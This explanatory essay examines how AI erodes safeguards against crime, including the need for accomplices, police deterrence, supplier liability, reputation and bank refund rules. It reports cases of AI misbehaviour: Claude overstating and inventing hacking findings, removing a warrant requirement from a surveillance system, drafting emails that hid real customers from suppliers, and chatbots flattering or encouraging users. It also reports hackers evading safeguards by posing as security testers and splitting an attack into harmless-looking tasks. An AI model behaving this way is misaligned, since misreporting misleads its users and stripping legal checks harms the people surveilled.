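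Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and had to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

However, this case is better evidence that AI can replace hacking labour than that it lets people work alone. The accomplice check depends on how many people take part, and that number need not fall when AI does more of the work. Ten hackers who hand 90 per cent of their work to AI could drop nine members, or they could all stay and attack ten times as many targets. Anthropic did not say how many people took part, or how many a similar campaign would have needed before. The group was also well resourced and apparently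 passed its access on to other teams afterwards.

The hackers deceived Claude much as they might have deceived a junior colleague. They claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into tasks that looked legitimate individually. Biopreparat's researchers were in a similar position to Claude. But the hackers' activity went on for so long that Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025, and the company spent the next ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts.

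Several security experts doubted this account. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces others would need to look for the same attackers, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. When the case alarmed a US senator, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the rival company Meta, told him that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, The Stack reported.

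The link to China is also disputed. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied involvement, and the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* noted that Anthropic had not said how it reached its conclusion. Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons: the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, the targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and the hackers kept office hours and took weekends off. He said he could not disclose everything.

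For the accomplice check, the doubts about Claude's autonomy matter much more than which government was behind the campaign, and Anthropic itself supplied some of the grounds for them. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. The computer scientist Toby Murray suggested in The Conversation that this may explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded. Without the technical traces, outsiders can't verify the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Google has similarly reported that China-linked hackers now use agents to automate large parts of their intrusions, which makes heavy automation more believable but doesn't confirm the number.

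### A lone activist in 2026

A case from spring 2026 comes closer to the lone offender in the formula. Anthropic describes a single French-speaking activist who used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think-tanks. The activist had a list of 42 targets and broke into the systems of at least 14. The activist also built a search engine for looking up by name people connected with a political movement, filled it with tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data, and published it on the dark web.

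The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use an AI model. Its activity therefore appeared in Anthropic's systems as that of the customers who owned the keys. This weakens the hope that a provider can serve as the check that accomplices would have been, since an offender using an honest customer's key is harder to spot and much harder to identify.

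Anthropic judged, but did not measure, that a campaign on this scale would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Lone hackers had broken into large organisations long before AI agents existed. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable, so they can't show how often one person now does the work of a team.

### Which help AI replaces

In all three campaigns, AI took over work that people do at a keyboard, but the offender still has to organise that work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk offenders from low-risk ones more than technical skill does. In the cases it reported in September 2026, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

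AI has been less able to replace people who must show their faces or do physical work. A China-based studio ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps, where over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The studio still hired people for live video calls, about one for every three AI personas, because users who suspected fraud wanted to see a real person. Each of those workers could in principle have reported the studio, although they were paid per message and per call and may not have known the whole scheme.

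In Yemen, a group building a guided rocket used Claude Code in place of software engineers. The group already had the hardware and some expertise. The rocket apparently failed its field test, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. AI reduced the need for programmers, but someone still had to build and fire the rocket.

Plotters also still need someone to supply materials. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods despite trade controls. Claude drafted emails that concealed who the real customers were. The suppliers could still refuse to sell, but they had less reason to. AI helped keep these accomplices ignorant, which protects a plotter almost as well as doing without them.

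It is harder to judge how much criminals need accomplices to handle money. An extortionist who receives Bitcoin usually needs an exchange, a broker or a friend with a bank account before he can spend it in shops, and any of these may turn him away or report him. But bots may be able to replace some of this help. Anthropic found that one Russian-speaking criminal had used them to open exchange accounts and pass the identity checks, and had stored the accounts for later use.

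The need for accomplices has therefore weakened most as a safeguard against crimes that offenders can commit entirely on a computer, such as data theft and extortion. It remains a stronger safeguard when a plan requires laboratories, factories or deliveries, where Aum also had most of its problems. Robots could weaken it there too, but none of these offenders had any that could do such work.

### Leaders without reluctant staff

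Leaders of firms and states also need accomplices, usually their own employees. An executive who wants to falsify accounts may need a bookkeeper's help, and a minister who wants to watch the opposition needs engineers and analysts, some of whom may resign or call a journalist. AI could reduce that dependence unless developers build systems that refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic reports that one contractor used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. At the contractor's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on individual phone numbers. With a team of human engineers, more people would have had the chance to object. In an operation that Anthropic links to the Chinese government, a single operator compiled dossiers on religious leaders that would otherwise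 have taken a team of analysts. Neither case shows that staff had refused to do the work, and AI may just have been cheaper. The Malian system runs on the agency's own premises with a local model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the contractor's account.

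## Detection and punishment: policing and criminal law

The fewer accomplices an offender needs, the more society relies on the police to expose him. Police prevent crime mainly through deterrence, which works only if would-be offenders expect to be caught.

### When a crime pays

The economist Gary Becker gave deterrence its standard mathematical form in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. He treated an offender as somebody who weighs a gain against a risk. In the simplest version the offender is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average outcome. If a crime brings him $G$, the police catch him with probability $p$, and capture costs him both the loot and a penalty worth $F$, his expected profit is

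$$E = (1-p)G - pF$$

Suppose a criminal gains $G = 10{,}000$ if he gets away with a crime and loses $F = 200{,}000$ if he is caught, counting the value he puts on years in prison. If the police catch him 2 per cent of the time, his expected profit is $0.98 \times 10{,}000 - 0.02 \times 200{,}000 = 5{,}800$. The crime stops being profitable on average once the probability of being caught, $p$, reaches $G/(G+F)$, or about 4.8 per cent.

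Legislators could try to make up for a low $p$ with a higher $F$. If $p$ is 2 per cent, they would need a penalty worth 490,000 to remove the profit, and if it is 0.5 per cent, almost 2 million. Prison terms can't keep growing like that, and longer ones may achieve little. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in his research review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. This is consistent with Becker's model if offenders like taking risks. However, much of the evidence concerns street crime, where offenders can see police patrols. With no patrols to see, an online fraudster may base his estimate of $p$ on whether he knows anyone who went to prison. The model also assumes that offenders fear punishment, which some of the most dangerous people do not.

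AI has little effect on $F$, but it can change every other factor in an offender's decision. It reduces the money and effort a crime takes, which the equation leaves out, so frauds with small gains become worthwhile. It may lower $p$ by helping the offender hide, or raise $p$ if the AI provider keeps records and reports him.

AI can also lower $p$ by increasing the number of crimes, even if it doesn't help offenders hide. Suppose detectives have time to solve 200 cases a year. If there are 10,000 crimes, $p$ is 2 per cent. If AI doubles the number of crimes and the police hire nobody, $p$ falls to 1 per cent and the expected profit rises from 5,800 to 7,900, which may tempt more people to offend. The effect is much weaker if the same offenders commit the extra crimes, because each arrest then accounts for more crimes.

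### The record for online crime

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Many victims never file a complaint. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) gives a figure about seven times as high in its headline.

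Call-centre fraud, in which callers pose as technical support staff or government officials, gives some idea of how often offenders are arrested. The FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about it in 2025. That year its 13 joint operations with Indian police led to about 175 arrests, or roughly one for every 460 complaints.

That ratio makes the risk to an offender look smaller than it is, because one offender usually has many victims. In December 2025, Indian police arrested six people from a network in Noida that had defrauded more than 600 Americans, or about a hundred victims per arrest. If that were typical, about 800 offenders would be behind the 80,000 complaints, and the 175 arrests would represent more than a fifth of those offenders. A San Diego case had 19 arrests and about 500 victims, which would imply about 3,000 offenders and an arrest rate of about 6 per cent. These rates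 may be too high because police rarely arrest everyone in a network, though counting arrests outside India would raise them. They also include arrests that do not lead to convictions.

Such cases also take a lot of police time. The San Diego warrants alone required more than 100 officers. If police forces can't spare that many people for each network, most networks will keep operating, even if they are easy to trace.

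Police can also reduce the gain from crime. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money before the thief moves it on. In 2025 it froze $679 million, or 58 per cent of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 incidents. If police could recover 58 per cent of the money stolen in every theft, the expected profit in the example above would drop from 5,800 to 116 with no extra arrests. But the frozen money was only about 3 per cent of all reported losses, and the method depends on victims reporting a theft quickly.

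The FBI counted AI-assisted crime separately for the first time in the 2025 report. The category covers 22,364 complaints, about 2 per cent of the total, and $893 million in losses. "AI related" is a label that IC3 uses to track the tool behind a crime, and complainants can add it only after choosing another crime type, such as investment fraud. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives a breakdown, which can be set against the FBI's totals:

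| Crime | Losses linked to AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7% |
| Business email fraud | over $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | over $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

The FBI has said that these totals may be too low, and iTnews infers that most victims of investment fraud can't tell when a criminal has used AI. That is plausible, although some victims may also blame AI for frauds that didn't involve it. If only one in five AI-assisted losses were labelled as such, AI would have played a part in about a fifth of all losses. Even then, many of these frauds would presumably have happened without AI.

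### Old obstacles and new ones

Police were already failing to keep up with online crime before AI could have made much difference. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Between 2024 and 2025, losses grew by another $4.3 billion. Even if all the losses labelled as AI-related were new, they would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

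Complaints about phishing fell by 36 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although experiments suggest that AI is particularly useful for phishing. Complaints could fall even if AI helped phishers, because better messages may fool people who would otherwise have reported an attempt, and people who lose money may report the theft as another type of crime.

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of internet crime, describes several obstacles to investigations that have nothing to do with AI. Encrypted messaging hides evidence. Service providers often delete data before investigators ask for it. Criminals rent servers through chains of sub-leases in several countries, so each request for evidence must go through another legal system. They also disguise their traffic by routing it through hijacked household devices. Europol wants providers to keep more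 data and give police better access to it. Everyone would lose some privacy as a result, and Europol, as a police agency, has an interest in asking for these powers.

The closure of Archetyp Market, a drug market on the dark web, shows both what cross-border policing can do and where it falls short. The market had more than 600,000 users and had handled at least €250 million in sales since 2020. In June 2025, police in Germany, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden shut it down, arrested its administrator in Barcelona, took action against a moderator and six of the largest sellers, and seized assets worth €7.8 million. Two other large markets closed soon afterwards, possibly because their administrators feared they would be next.

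In July a new market, BlackOps, opened with almost 42,000 listings, and by the end of November it had nearly 64,000, compared with about 17,000 on Archetyp. This looks like displacement, in which a blocked offender moves to another tool, target, place or method. However, listings don't measure sales. Europol adds that markets now close sooner and that users trust them less, so the raids did make the trade riskier.

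AI does create some new problems for police. Europol warns of a widening "velocity gap", because AI lets criminals prepare attacks faster, run more of them and tailor them to each victim while police procedures stay slow. AI-made images of child abuse also make it harder to identify victims, since investigators may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist.

Some of this was foreseeable years ago. In *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) reviewed the early literature and found that social media companies were already at a disadvantage, because running a bot cost far less than paying someone to check whether an account was one. They also expected autonomous agents to make perpetrators harder to trace. They noted that no social media bot could yet pass for a human in a proper test, so a trained person could still spot one. That protection is much weaker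 now that AI models out-argue professional debaters in text.

### New offences

In 2025, New York's legislature made AI-generated sexual images of a real child a felony at the same level as real images. The Onondaga County sheriff's department has since made its first arrest in a case involving AI. The man arrested allegedly put a child's face on a person in an explicit image. According to WRVO's *AI-aided crime begins to arrive, forcing police to play catch-up*, Sheriff Toby Shelley expects more reports as people learn about the law, and local police are still being trained to handle such cases.

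In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The United Kingdom made sharing such deepfakes an offence in the Online Safety Act of 2023, and legislated against creating them in the Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025.

These laws matter because where an act is legal, $F$ is zero and detection deters nobody. They also count against the claim that legal institutions can't adjust in time, since open-weight image generators became widely available only in 2022. But the laws did little for people victimized in the years before they passed, and enforcement still requires somebody to report the image and the police to work out who made it.

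Most AI misuse needs no new offence, because fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. The difficult cases involve agents that go beyond their instructions. Criminal law generally requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind, and King and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent can separate the two. If somebody tells an agent to make money without asking how, and the agent manipulates a market, the user may not have intended or known about the crime. He also has a reason not to find out.

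Legislators could drop the requirement of a guilty mind, but King and colleagues cite the objection that this requirement is central to the criminal law's right to censure anybody. If legislators only lowered the threshold, the punishment for serious offences might be too light from the victim's point of view and still too harsh for a defendant who wasn't really at fault. These problems don't protect a person who gives an agent a plainly criminal order.

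Others want to reorganise the police. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, proposed an AI crime taskforce within Britain's National Crime Agency. It could build expertise that a local fraud squad can't afford. But AI is used in many kinds of crime, and a unit that took over every case involving AI would split fraud investigations according to whether the fraudster had used it. The US authorities have instead organised their Scam Center Strike Force around a type of crime, cryptocurrency investment fraud run from compounds in South-East Asia. It brings together prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service, and works with the Treasury and the State Department. An AI unit would probably be more useful lending specialists and software to teams like this one than running its own cases.

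### Making the supplier pay

Even if the police never find an offender, the company that supplied the AI model can usually be found and has assets. Making the company liable for the damage would direct the threat of punishment at a party that takes it seriously. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the legal scholar proposes doing this through tort law, the part of civil law under which people sue for injuries other than broken contracts.

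Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability, meaning the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. His main reason is that developers know more than regulators about how to make a model safe, although even they don't know enough. A regulator has to say in advance which precautions to take, whereas a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for the right precautions itself, or to delay a release. Weil does not oppose safety rules, provided they leave victims free to sue.

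Compensation can't cover the worst disasters. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages, and insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident could have been much worse. In his example, a system that caused limited harm had also carried a one-in-10,000 risk of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction.

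With eight billion people alive, those risks amount to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the figure that the interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives for US regulators, the total would be $81 billion. Weil would divide it among all the cases in which victims can collect, so no single lawsuit would have to cover the whole amount. But almost all of the total comes from the estimated risk of extinction, which nobody can measure. If that risk were one in ten million, the total would fall to $9 billion.

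Filan doubted that juries could make such calculations, since they might pick numbers at random or just punish the bigger party. Weil replied that random errors don't matter much, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average, and only a systematic bias would distort their decisions. But a systematic bias seems quite likely if experts disagree about the risk by a factor of ten or more and juries tend to believe one side. Current US law is another obstacle, because it allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation.

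Weil's reasoning also applies less well to a model that a criminal misuses than to one that fails on its own. Courts have often been reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a customer's deliberate crime, especially one the supplier could not have foreseen. Strict liability would remove some of that protection, but it might lead developers to turn away honest chemists and security researchers, because a developer would pay for the rare disaster and receive only a fraction of the benefit from legitimate users' work.

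Open-weight models complicate this further. If one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, Weil thinks a victim might be able to sue all three. In many US states, the victim could collect the full damages from any one of them, and that company could then claim shares from the others. This liability gives the original developer a strong reason to think before publishing the model's files. But it does nothing about files that are already public, and a developer in a country that ignores American judgments is about as hard to reach as a foreign fraudster.

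### Police with AI of their own

Many police forces already use AI too. In *We brought the FBI out of the past*, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, describes software that transcribes calls to the bureau's tip line, summarises them, compares them with other reports and ranks them by urgency. Another system looks for people who have burned or cut their fingertips to avoid identification, and in 2025 it found 34 of them. Automated matching used to miss these people. The bureau now has more than 140 uses for AI, according to Fox News' *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026).

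The fingerprint system is a good example of AI raising $p$ for someone who tries to hide. The evidence for the tip line is less clear. In CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*, deputy director Christopher Raia says AI has cut the time from tip to action from weeks to hours or even minutes. He mentions a North Carolina man sentenced to two years in prison for posting threats to attack a preschool, and says the case might otherwise have waited days or weeks. Patel, apparently describing the same case, writes that the FBI stopped "an attacker plotting a mass shooting", but the man was sentenced for making threats.

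Both men have an interest in making the programme look successful, and neither compares cases handled with AI to similar cases handled without it. Patel also says that the FBI found 30 per cent more missing children in 2025 than the year before, largely thanks to improvements such as AI. The bureau changed much else that year, so AI's contribution is hard to verify. In 2025 the US murder rate reached a 20-year low and robbery fell by 18.5 per cent, but Raia himself attributes the decline in violent crime to a combination of causes. Reported losses to online crime, where criminals also have AI, rose that year.

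Police adopt new software more slowly than criminals do. A fraudster can use a new model the day it comes out, while a police department has to find the money, choose a supplier, train its officers and get legal approval. Mark43, which sells software to more than 300 US public safety agencies, said dozens of them were using, testing or evaluating its AI features, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Montgomery County's police department, one of the largest in Maryland, was still exploring possible uses for AI in July 2026. Patel claims that AI had "almost zero role" at the FBI when he arrived in 2025. That may be unfair to his predecessors, since US police have used facial recognition and other automated tools for years, but it suggests that the bureau was late to adopt newer ones.

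Some of the delay is deliberate. California and Utah require police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report, and more than a dozen states regulate facial recognition, drones or number-plate readers. The US has no consistent national rules. At least 30 US cities have ended or cancelled contracts for number-plate readers since early 2025, amid worries about surveillance and data sharing. Officers have also abused these systems. A former policeman in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to using cameras and police databases to follow his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals. To keep such tools, police will need audit logs and outside supervision, which take time and money. Using AI to look for dangerous people before anyone has reported them raises harder questions.

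Evidence also has to withstand challenge in court. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson expects investigators to put all their data into a model, ask it for the most likely suspect and then check whether the answer is right. "We've never started with an answer and made people work backwards," he told the news service Stateline. Officers may notice what fits the answer and overlook what doesn't, and the defence may have no good way to question how the model reached it. A judge might then exclude the evidence, or admit it and convict the wrong person. A wrongful conviction also weakens deterrence, because an innocent person goes to prison while the offender stays free.

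AI helps police least when offenders are abroad. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised groups in South-East Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. American prosecutors can do little to deter forced workers, so they have to reach the people who run the groups, and they need local police to do it. The chance of capture, $p$, is the chance that an offender is identified multiplied by the chance that he is arrested once identified. Suppose local police arrest 5 per cent of the people whom American investigators identify. If AI raises the chance of identification from 20 to 80 per cent, $p$ rises from 1 to 4 per cent, and the crime in the earlier example is still worth committing. If local police also raise their arrest rate to 10 per cent, $p$ reaches 8 per cent and the crime is no longer worth committing.

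## Upbringing, reputation and markets

Where the police can't reach an offender, a society depends on the three controls that work largely without the state: upbringing, reputation and markets.

### Upbringing

The American sociologist Travis Hirschi thought crime needs no special explanation, because it is often the easiest way to get something. In *Causes of Delinquency* (1969) he asked why most people don't commit it, and answered that four bonds hold them back. Attachment is caring what parents, teachers and friends think. Commitment is having something to lose, such as a career. Involvement is being busy with ordinary life, and belief is accepting that the rules are right. The theory predicts that people with weak bonds offend more, whatever their social class.

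He surveyed thousands of pupils in Richmond, California, and found that boys who were close to their parents had committed fewer offences, in poor and better-off families alike. Involvement mattered less than he had expected. But a single survey can't show which came first, and getting into trouble may damage a boy's relations with his parents. In a 1985 study, the criminologist Robert Agnew followed boys over time and found that their bonds explained very little of their later delinquency.

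If Hirschi was right that temptation is ordinary, AI could increase crime without making anyone more wicked. Some people with weak social bonds have stayed honest only because fraud was too much work, and AI reduces that work.

AI might also weaken social bonds. The evidence on isolation comes mainly from a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people. But the trial didn't measure crime, and it randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chatted more.

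In at least one well-documented case, a chatbot encouraged an attacker. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika, which told him it was impressed when he said he was an assassin. He was psychotic, and he had tried to get jobs that would bring him near the royal family before he signed up for the app. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but it didn't give him the idea. Milder encouragement is common. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. In their experiments, people who had talked to a flattering model about a quarrel became less willing to make up.

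The best evidence concerns people's distance from the act. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead tell a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, without having to tell it to lie, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty. AI models also carried out openly dishonest instructions much more often than human helpers did. The drop in honesty supports Brundage and colleagues' prediction about psychological distance, but it may not carry over to crimes such as robbing a pensioner, because these lies involved small sums and no visible victim.

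### Reputation

Reputation deters a cheat only if people can recognise him and he needs their trust again. Suppose a trader can gain £1,000 by cheating a customer, but would lose future business worth £20,000 if he were recognised. He does better on average by being honest as long as the chance of recognition is above 5 per cent. If he can open a new account under another name, that chance drops close to zero. Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that this also harms honest people, because everybody then has reason to distrust newcomers.

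AI helps criminals avoid being judged on their reputation. They can clone a voice or face to impersonate someone the victim already trusts, or invent new identities as often as they like to leave a bad reputation behind.

The engineering firm Arup lost money to the first kind of fraud in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. He suspected phishing until he joined a video call and saw the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. He made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and learned of the fraud only when he checked with head office. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) puts the loss at $25.6 million. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage, so the fake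 colleagues could give orders but hardly hold a conversation. A call to the real officer's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud.

Such attempts are now common. *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 297 senior security managers by the research firm Gartner. In the previous year, 41 per cent had seen at least one incident with a faked voice on an employee's audio call, and 36 per cent had seen one on a video call. Email fraud was more widespread, at 79 per cent. These figures include attempts that failed.

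British losses suggest that invented traders and investment firms are a bigger problem than fake bosses. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association UK Finance, divides "authorised" fraud, in which victims send the money themselves, by whether they paid the person they meant to pay. Criminals posing as somebody else, such as a supplier, the bank or the police, took about £139 million in 2025. Those posing as the victim's own chief executive took only £5.6 million, the lowest figure since 2021. Losses rose by 35 per cent to £437 million in cases where victims paid the intended person, who turned out to be a fraud. This group includes fake investments, shops and romances. UK Finance doesn't count how many of these frauds used AI, but the studio with 4,700 AI personas shows how cheaply criminals can now create fake suitors.

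### What a scam has to earn

Criminals need not only victims but profitable ones. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, used this to explain why most people who neglect their computer security come to no harm. A targeted scam pays only if the success rate $s$ times the loss $L$ exceeds the cost $c$ of an attempt:

$$sL > c$$

If each attempt costs $50 and 1 per cent succeed, only victims with more than $5,000 to lose are worth targeting. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the threshold falls to $100.

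Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, listed spear phishing and the long correspondence of an advance-fee scam among the attacks that take work for each victim. AI now automates that work. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that criminals who did it themselves needed victims who were visibly richer than average.

Finding those victims is itself difficult. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the criminal needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, so he has to find a sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. If AI makes each attempt fifty times cheaper, he needs only one success in 1,000, and a sign that is ten times as common will do. Herley notes that a mammogram flags about 94 per cent of women with cancer and 6.5 per cent of those without, a ratio of about 14. A criminal who chose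 victims that accurately would lose money at the original cost but make a profit at the lower one.

But AI doesn't make it much cheaper to get the money out. Banks can reverse many transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley considered mules the real bottleneck in password theft, since each is good for only one or two transfers. If moving the money costs $m$ per successful theft, and banks stop a fraction $b$ of the payments, the condition becomes

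$$L > \frac{c}{s(1-b)} + m$$

With $s$ still at 1 per cent, the smallest loss that makes a scam worthwhile is:

| Obstacles | Attempt costs $50 | Attempt costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $100 |
| Moving the money costs $500 | $5,500 | $600 |
| The same, and banks stop 70% of payments | $17,167 | $833 |

With these inputs, which are only illustrative, a cheap scam depends much more on the mules than on the cost of reaching people. Blocking 70 per cent of payments saves victims a great deal of money but raises the threshold for a $1 scam by only $233, whereas doubling the cost of mules would raise it by $500.

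British card fraud largely fits this reasoning. According to UK Finance, the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record 3.8 million. But most of the fall in average loss came before generative AI, and UK Finance attributes it to one-time passcodes, which limit how much a thief can take from each card. In the first half of 2026, cases of unauthorised fraud, nearly all of which involve cards, fell by 17 per cent, as The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports, so cheap attacks evidently don't have to keep increasing the number of victims.

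### Banks that share the loss

British banks use a check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. Euro-area banks have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. This catches a criminal who poses as a customer's solicitor but has an account in another name. It doesn't help someone who believes in a fake investment firm and pays the account he intended to pay. Checks for unusual payments can miss these scams too, because they often begin with small amounts.

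Britain has gone further by making payment firms bear the loss. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most consumers tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. The recipient's bank therefore has a reason, which few banks had before, to look for money mules among its customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the payments regulator, found that the value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, but differences between firms suggest that the rules had an effect. Scam money received, relative to a firm's size, fell by 52 to 94 per cent at the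 five firms where it had been highest and by at most 23 per cent at the five where it had been lowest.

UK Finance, by contrast, recorded a 19 per cent rise in authorised fraud in 2025, to £576 million. Much of the disagreement arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. Victims of fake investments take up to 18 months on average to report them, so Frontier Economics could say little about investment scams, the costliest kind.

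Delay is a weaker explanation for the rise in the first half of 2026, when authorised fraud cases grew by another 25 per cent and losses by 22 per cent, to £316 million, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). Fake sales made up 69 per cent of the cases, and a buyer usually notices within weeks that nothing has arrived. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which counts only claims over domestic transfers by consumers, describes their number as steady up to March. This may mean that the rules are holding down the scams they cover while others grow.

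Frontier Economics also found signs that some scams had shifted to other kinds of payment. Between 2023 and 2025, losses from scam payments abroad, which the rules don't cover, rose from £21 million to £60 million, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Frontier Economics estimates that the rules cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year and concludes that the benefits are greater. But if the whole £39 million rise in payments abroad came from scams displaced by the rules, the fall in scams would shrink to £34 million, which is less than the cost. Some of the rise probably has other causes, and Frontier Economics thinks that scams would have grown without the rules, so the policy may still be worth its cost, though only by a small margin.

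There is little sign that guaranteed refunds have made people careless, as critics had feared. According to the regulator, firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, although some firms told Frontier Economics that this ground is hard to use. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 per cent of consumers knew that the policy existed, so it could hardly have made the rest careless.

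The companies whose services criminals use to find victims mostly don't share the loss. UK Finance says that 66 per cent of authorised fraud cases in 2025 began online and another 17 per cent by phone or text message, and it wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute. Its members would save money if they did, but the argument is sound, because a platform that earns money from a fraudulent advert has little reason to reject it. In one trial, intelligence from the banks helped a large platform detect 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts.

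### Insurers

Insurers are excluding some AI harms and explicitly covering others. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies published wording that lets insurers exclude harm from generative AI. One insurer, Berkley, has an "absolute" exclusion for any use of AI by anybody, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* (2026). Cyber insurers have begun to state that they cover transfers made on a deepfake's instructions. *BOXX Insurance adds affirmative AI and deepfake coverage to Cyberboxx Business policy* (Recamara, 2026) reports one example from July. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, limits for AI claims can be low, such as $500,000 under a policy that otherwise pays up to $5 million.

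Insurance can reduce fraud if cover depends on precautions, such as ringing a known number before changing a supplier's bank details. There are no good figures yet on whether these new terms have reduced fraud. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, which makes AI losses hard to price, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. They may also be slow to see the danger to themselves. *Insurers Filed Deepfakes Under Cybersecurity. The Risk Walked Into The Claims File* (Hinton, 2026) describes a search of filings from 49 insurers. Six insurers mentioned deepfakes, but none of them connected deepfakes with the photographs and documents that customers submit with claims. A company that sells voice-based risk assessment paid for the study, and insurers may check photographs without saying so in their annual reports.

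### Marks, credentials and identifiers

Reputation works only if people can reliably tell who made something or who they are dealing with, and several newer tools try to restore that ability.

*Content provenance marks* record where a file came from. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a note of how the file was made and signs it cryptographically, so that later changes to the file or the note can be detected. Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and several camera makers support it. The note can reveal who took a picture, when and where, which could endanger a photographer in a dictatorship, though the standard lets people omit these details.

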